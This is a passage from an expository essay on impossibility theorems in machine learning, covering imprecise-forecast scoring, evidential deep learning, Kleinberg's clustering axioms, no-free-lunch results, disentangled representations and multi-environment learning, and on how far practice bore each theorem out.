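A forecaster can also express epistemic uncertainty with a range, such as "between 40 and 60 percent". Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. They met a similar obstacle a decade earlier, when Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce are incompatible: that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that beliefs should often be imprecise.

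*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves a related result. Suppose a scoring rule must give an honest range at least as high an average score as any other report, under every probability in that range. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin would report a range of 0 to 100 percent, which includes certain heads and certain tails. That answer must therefore score at least as well as any other however the coin lands, so a forecaster who knows that the chance of heads is exactly 70 percent could also give it and lose nothing. The precise answer can score at least as well only if the rule gives every answer the same score, in which case it doesn't reward knowledge.

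Researchers have found ways around this by changing what they require of a score. One approach uses a second score to break ties in the first. Another bases the score on a particular decision, or on a rule for making decisions, such as judging each option by its worst case within the range. A forecaster who knows how someone will use the range can then have a reason to report it honestly. These scores reward a range for being useful for that purpose, so an honest answer for one user may not be the best answer for another.

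### A theorem that came before the measurements

This is one of the better examples of a theorem predicting a failure. Bengs and colleagues published their results in 2022 and 2023, before the experiments of 2024, and the failures had the causes that the mathematics describes. Distributions collapsed to a point under the averaged loss, and their spread was arbitrary when the loss used only the mean.

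The case has weaknesses, though. Developers had been using these methods since 2018, so the theorems came before the measurements but not before the fault itself. The three researchers who proved the theorems also worked on the study by Jürgens and colleagues, which set out to illustrate the theory. The experiments by Shen and colleagues are more independent, but they tested penalised losses. The 2022 proofs for those losses were faulty, and the 2023 theorem doesn't specify what will go wrong with them. The formula that accounts for the constant uncertainty appeared in the same paper as the measurements.

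Researchers still use evidential deep learning despite the warnings. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) tells physicists that the method's reported epistemic uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless uses the method to estimate uncertainty. The software library *probly* (2026) includes it too, with a final penalty weight of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, a larger image collection. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the loss in a more principled way and reports better results than other evidential methods on data sets that include medical ones. The older methods also had good benchmark results, so such results don't settle whether the warnings still apply.

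Jürgens and colleagues write that evidential deep learning is gaining prominence in safety-critical fields, and the methods they analyse include a 2021 system that navigates by lidar. A vehicle that slows down whenever its uncertainty is unusually high may work well enough if its uncertainty estimates are in the right order, but one that relies on the size of the number could be overconfident on an unfamiliar road. The evidence shows that the numbers are wrong, but neither team measured whether trusting them harms drivers or patients.

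## Which impossibility theorems did practitioners set aside, and at what cost?

Practitioners still use evidential deep learning, even though theorems correctly predicted its faults. They have also set aside three better-known results, about grouping data, about learning in general, and about finding the separate factors behind a set of images. Ignoring the first two seems to have done them little harm, but the problem described by the third turned up in thousands of trained models.

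### Grouping data

A clustering method sorts items into groups, or clusters, using only the distances between them. A shop might measure how much its customers' purchases differ and then look for types of customer. In 2002, long before co-writing one of the fairness theorems, Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proposed three axioms for such methods:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
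- Richness: for every way of dividing the items into clusters, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the clusters don't change.

No method satisfies all three. Richness requires some set of distances to put every item in a single cluster. Let a be the smallest of those distances. Consistency then requires a single cluster for any data set in which no distance exceeds a. We can shrink the distances in any other data set below a by multiplying them all by the same small number, and scale invariance requires its clusters to stay the same. So every data set must form a single cluster, which violates richness. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that excusing methods from ever producing a single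 cluster doesn't help. Kleinberg had already proved a more general version, in which the conflict arises whenever one possible result subdivides another.

Consistency forbids some sensible behaviour. Suppose six customers are all 10 apart from one another, and a method puts them in one cluster. The distances within two trios then shrink to 0.1, while the trios stay 10 apart. There are now two obvious groups, but consistency still requires one cluster because no distance has grown. *Clustering Redemption* raises the same objection and shows that it applies even when the original clusters are very distinct.

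In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg set up the problem. Tightening the clusters and moving them apart should never make the original clustering worse, but it may make a different clustering better than the original. They therefore applied the axioms to scores for clusterings instead of to clustering methods, so consistency requires only that such a change never worsens the original clustering's score.

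One of their scores picks a centre from each cluster. For every other item, it divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. A low average is good because it means items are much closer to their own centre than to any other. Suppose eight customers form four pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 10 between pairs. Two of the pairs then move to a distance of 1,000 from the other two.

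| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Four clusters of one pair each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two clusters of two pairs each | 0.7 | 0.007 |

The four-cluster answer is as good as before, but the two-cluster answer is now better. This score satisfies all three restated axioms. A program that always returned the best-scoring clustering would still violate Kleinberg's version of consistency. His theorem therefore still holds, but in this example the program should violate that axiom.

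Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to let the user choose the number of clusters, k. *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) describes a weaker axiom, k-richness, which requires only that a method be able to produce every division into exactly k clusters. Single linkage satisfies this axiom and the other two. It starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest members until k remain. The widely used k-means method also works with a fixed k, but Kleinberg proved that it violates consistency. Its users could have switched to single linkage to satisfy that axiom, but they evidently didn't think it was worth switching.

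A third approach is to return a tree of clusters within clusters instead of a single set of clusters. When the six customers split into trios, such a method can keep the cluster of six and add the trios inside it. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) proved that infinitely many of these methods, including a form of single linkage, satisfy tree versions of the three axioms. Similar forms of other standard methods, such as average linkage and Ward's method, do not. Anyone who needs a single set of clusters still has to choose a level of the tree, which brings back the original conflict.

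Nobody seems to have traced a failure in practice to Kleinberg's theorem. The examples in these papers, like the ones above, are constructed. A shop that chooses k badly will get a poor set of customer types, but that could happen even if the axioms were compatible.

### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert published a result that seems to threaten all of machine learning. Averaged equally over every possible rule for labelling examples as one of two kinds, even the most sophisticated learning algorithm is right about exactly half of the examples it has not seen, the same as guessing.

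Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty breakfasts. Any strategy makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This holds for always guessing "tasty", for guessing the same as yesterday, and even for guessing the opposite of yesterday.

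This theorem is an averaging argument, whereas the others here show that certain desirable properties conflict. Its conclusion depends on giving every history equal weight, which makes tomorrow's oatmeal a coin toss whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the cook is either good all week or bad all week, so only two histories can occur. If each strategy starts by guessing "tasty", the average number of mistakes in three days is 0.5 for guessing the same as yesterday, 1.5 for always guessing "tasty", and 2.5 for guessing the opposite.

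Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify believing that the real world departs from equal weights in its favour. He did not claim that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the equal weights, which amount to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept a weaker theorem that doesn't need equal weights. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Each such algorithm therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. As with Arrow's theorem, the domain is unrestricted, so the guaranteed failure may be on a task that nobody ever meets.

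Real data sets are very different from the typical case in Wolpert's average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two by how far a computer can compress them. A file of random bits has less than a one in 10²⁹ chance of being compressible by 100 bits or more. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image and tabular data sets, the labels of most of them took up far less space than random labels would.

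Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even on kinds of data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Language models gave simpler number sequences higher probability, even before training. Other researchers had often cited the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to design a special algorithm for each problem. Instead, developers now largely use one architecture, the transformer, for text, images and much else.

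Using one design for everything may still have drawbacks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven data sets of ordinary text, computer code and school mathematics. They replaced the transformer's standard activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input, with curves tuned to one data set. Only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning to the final model.

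The tuned versions beat a strong standard transformer on all seven data sets. Curves tuned to ordinary text also helped with code, but those tuned to mathematics did badly on text. In mathematics, tuning improved accuracy by 1.3 percent for a model trained on all 56 types of question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 percent for models trained on a single type. So a general design gives up some performance, though Wolpert's theorem couldn't have predicted how much. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the gain might disappear in larger ones.

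Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, object to dismissing the no-free-lunch theorem because of past success. Suppose a function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we know it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would expect it to map 0 to 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the three known values equally well, and it maps 0 to 9. If we prefer the first answer because simple rules have worked before, we are assuming that the next problem will resemble earlier ones. The no-free-lunch argument applies to that assumption too.

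Ebtekar and colleagues are right that no record of success can prove the next problem will be learnable. This is David Hume's problem of induction, which affects physics and cooking as much as machine learning and gives a developer no reason to expect one algorithm to fail before another. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend preferring short programs, given everything already known, which is close to the bias that Goldblum and colleagues found in working networks.

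### Finding the factors behind the data

The third result concerns disentangled representations. A picture of a simple shape might depend on the shape's size, brightness and position. Researchers wanted networks to discover such factors from unlabelled pictures and store each as a separate number, so that changing the shape's size would change only one number.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose size s and brightness b vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve. Now define

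u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

Like s and b, u and v vary independently and follow the same bell curves. A network that stores u and v can reproduce every picture as well as one that stores s and b, but a change in size alters both u and v. No one can tell from the pictures alone which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent, continuously varying factors have infinitely many such mixtures, in which every new number depends on every original factor.

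The researchers recognized that real pictures might still have some structure that a well-chosen method could exploit, so they tested whether existing methods did so. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six strengths of each method's main setting, 50 random starting points and seven data sets. Because they knew the true factors, they could score how well each model had separated those factors.

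The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in scores, and method and setting together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. None of the measures that a developer could compute without labels reliably identified the good runs.

The team also chose a method and setting on labelled data, then used them elsewhere. The table shows how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model.

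| Where the best setting came from | At least as good as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

A developer with a new, unlabelled data set is in the position of the last two rows, where the advantage over chance is small.

These results fit the theorem well. Some models did separate the factors, but nobody could identify those models without labels, as one would expect if the pictures alone can't distinguish a representation that separates the factors from one that mixes them. This doesn't prove that the theorem explains the results, because unreliable training could also make the starting point matter. The scores are also imperfect. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account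 of this research, reports that they don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

Locatello and colleagues cite a similar result that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999, so a warning was available well before the six methods appeared in 2017 and 2018. Setting it aside mainly harmed researchers, who had proposed one method after another on the grounds that each separated factors better. The methods' benefits were also doubtful, because models with higher scores did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task.

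More recent theorems identify assumptions that are enough to recover the factors without labels. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that a method can do this, even if the factors are correlated, under two main assumptions and some technical ones. Each factor must change the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes that the other factors cause, and every combination of factor values must be possible. For a ball on a rectangular field, the second assumption favours describing its position by length and width rather than by distance and angle from the centre, because the largest distances are possible only at some angles. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reaches related conclusions with few assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

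The theorem from Simon and colleagues is consistent with the one from Locatello and colleagues, though Simon and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues had ruled it out only for arbitrary data, and had said that suitable assumptions could make it possible. When the factors are independent, Simon and colleagues still have to exclude cases where more than one follows a bell curve, as in the example with size and brightness. Their theorem may explain why some methods do well on artificial pictures, where the assumptions hold. A developer who wants to separate age from hair length in photographs would need a reason to believe the assumptions hold there too.

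### Learning from many places at once

These three results fared differently because different parts of them matched reality. Kleinberg's domain is realistic, since the proof also works for points in ordinary space, but the consistency axiom requires something users shouldn't want. No free lunch has no axiom to reject, but its equal weighting of all possible tasks doesn't describe real data. In disentanglement, the goal was reasonable and the existing methods had no dependable way to exclude the mixtures, so the difficulty appeared on ordinary test data.

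A less familiar theorem has not yet been tested in this way. *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) adapts Arrow's theorem to algorithms that learn from several environments, such as hospitals with different patients. Each hospital measures the error of every candidate model, and the algorithm chooses one. Muandet requires the algorithm's choices from larger and smaller sets of models to be consistent with each other, and to satisfy versions of Arrow's Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship conditions, with hospitals as the voters and models as the options. The choice must also stay the same if any hospital changes the scale on which it measures errors.

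With three or more hospitals, no algorithm satisfies all of these conditions. The scale condition deserves the most suspicion. Suppose two models have these error rates:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 5% | 5% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Model G | 6% | 6% | 10% | 7.3% |

Model G has the lower average. If hospital 3 divided its figures by 100, the averages would be 3.5 for F and 4.0 for G, reversing the ranking. Averaging therefore violates the scale condition. But all three hospitals count the same kind of mistake, so a fall of 30 points at one outweighs a rise of one point at each of the others. An algorithm that satisfied the scale condition would have to discard this useful information.

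Muandet recognises that the theorem depends on whether such comparisons make sense, and doubts that they always do. The same gain in accuracy might matter more to patients in Baltimore than in Bangkok, and errors on images and on text may have no common scale. Federated learning, in which hospitals or phones train a shared model without sharing their data, usually minimises a weighted sum of local errors. Summing the errors assumes that they are comparable, and under that assumption the theorem does not apply.

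The paper contains no experiments. Muandet cites benchmarks in which algorithms designed for many environments failed to beat ordinary training, and attributes this to the theorem. However, the only algorithm that satisfies all the conditions except non-dictatorship learns from a single environment, whereas ordinary training pools the data from all of them. Pooling already violates the scale condition, so its success is evidence that learning from many environments is possible. A better test would use environments whose errors have no agreed common scale, and check whether the choice of scale determines which environments the model performs well in.
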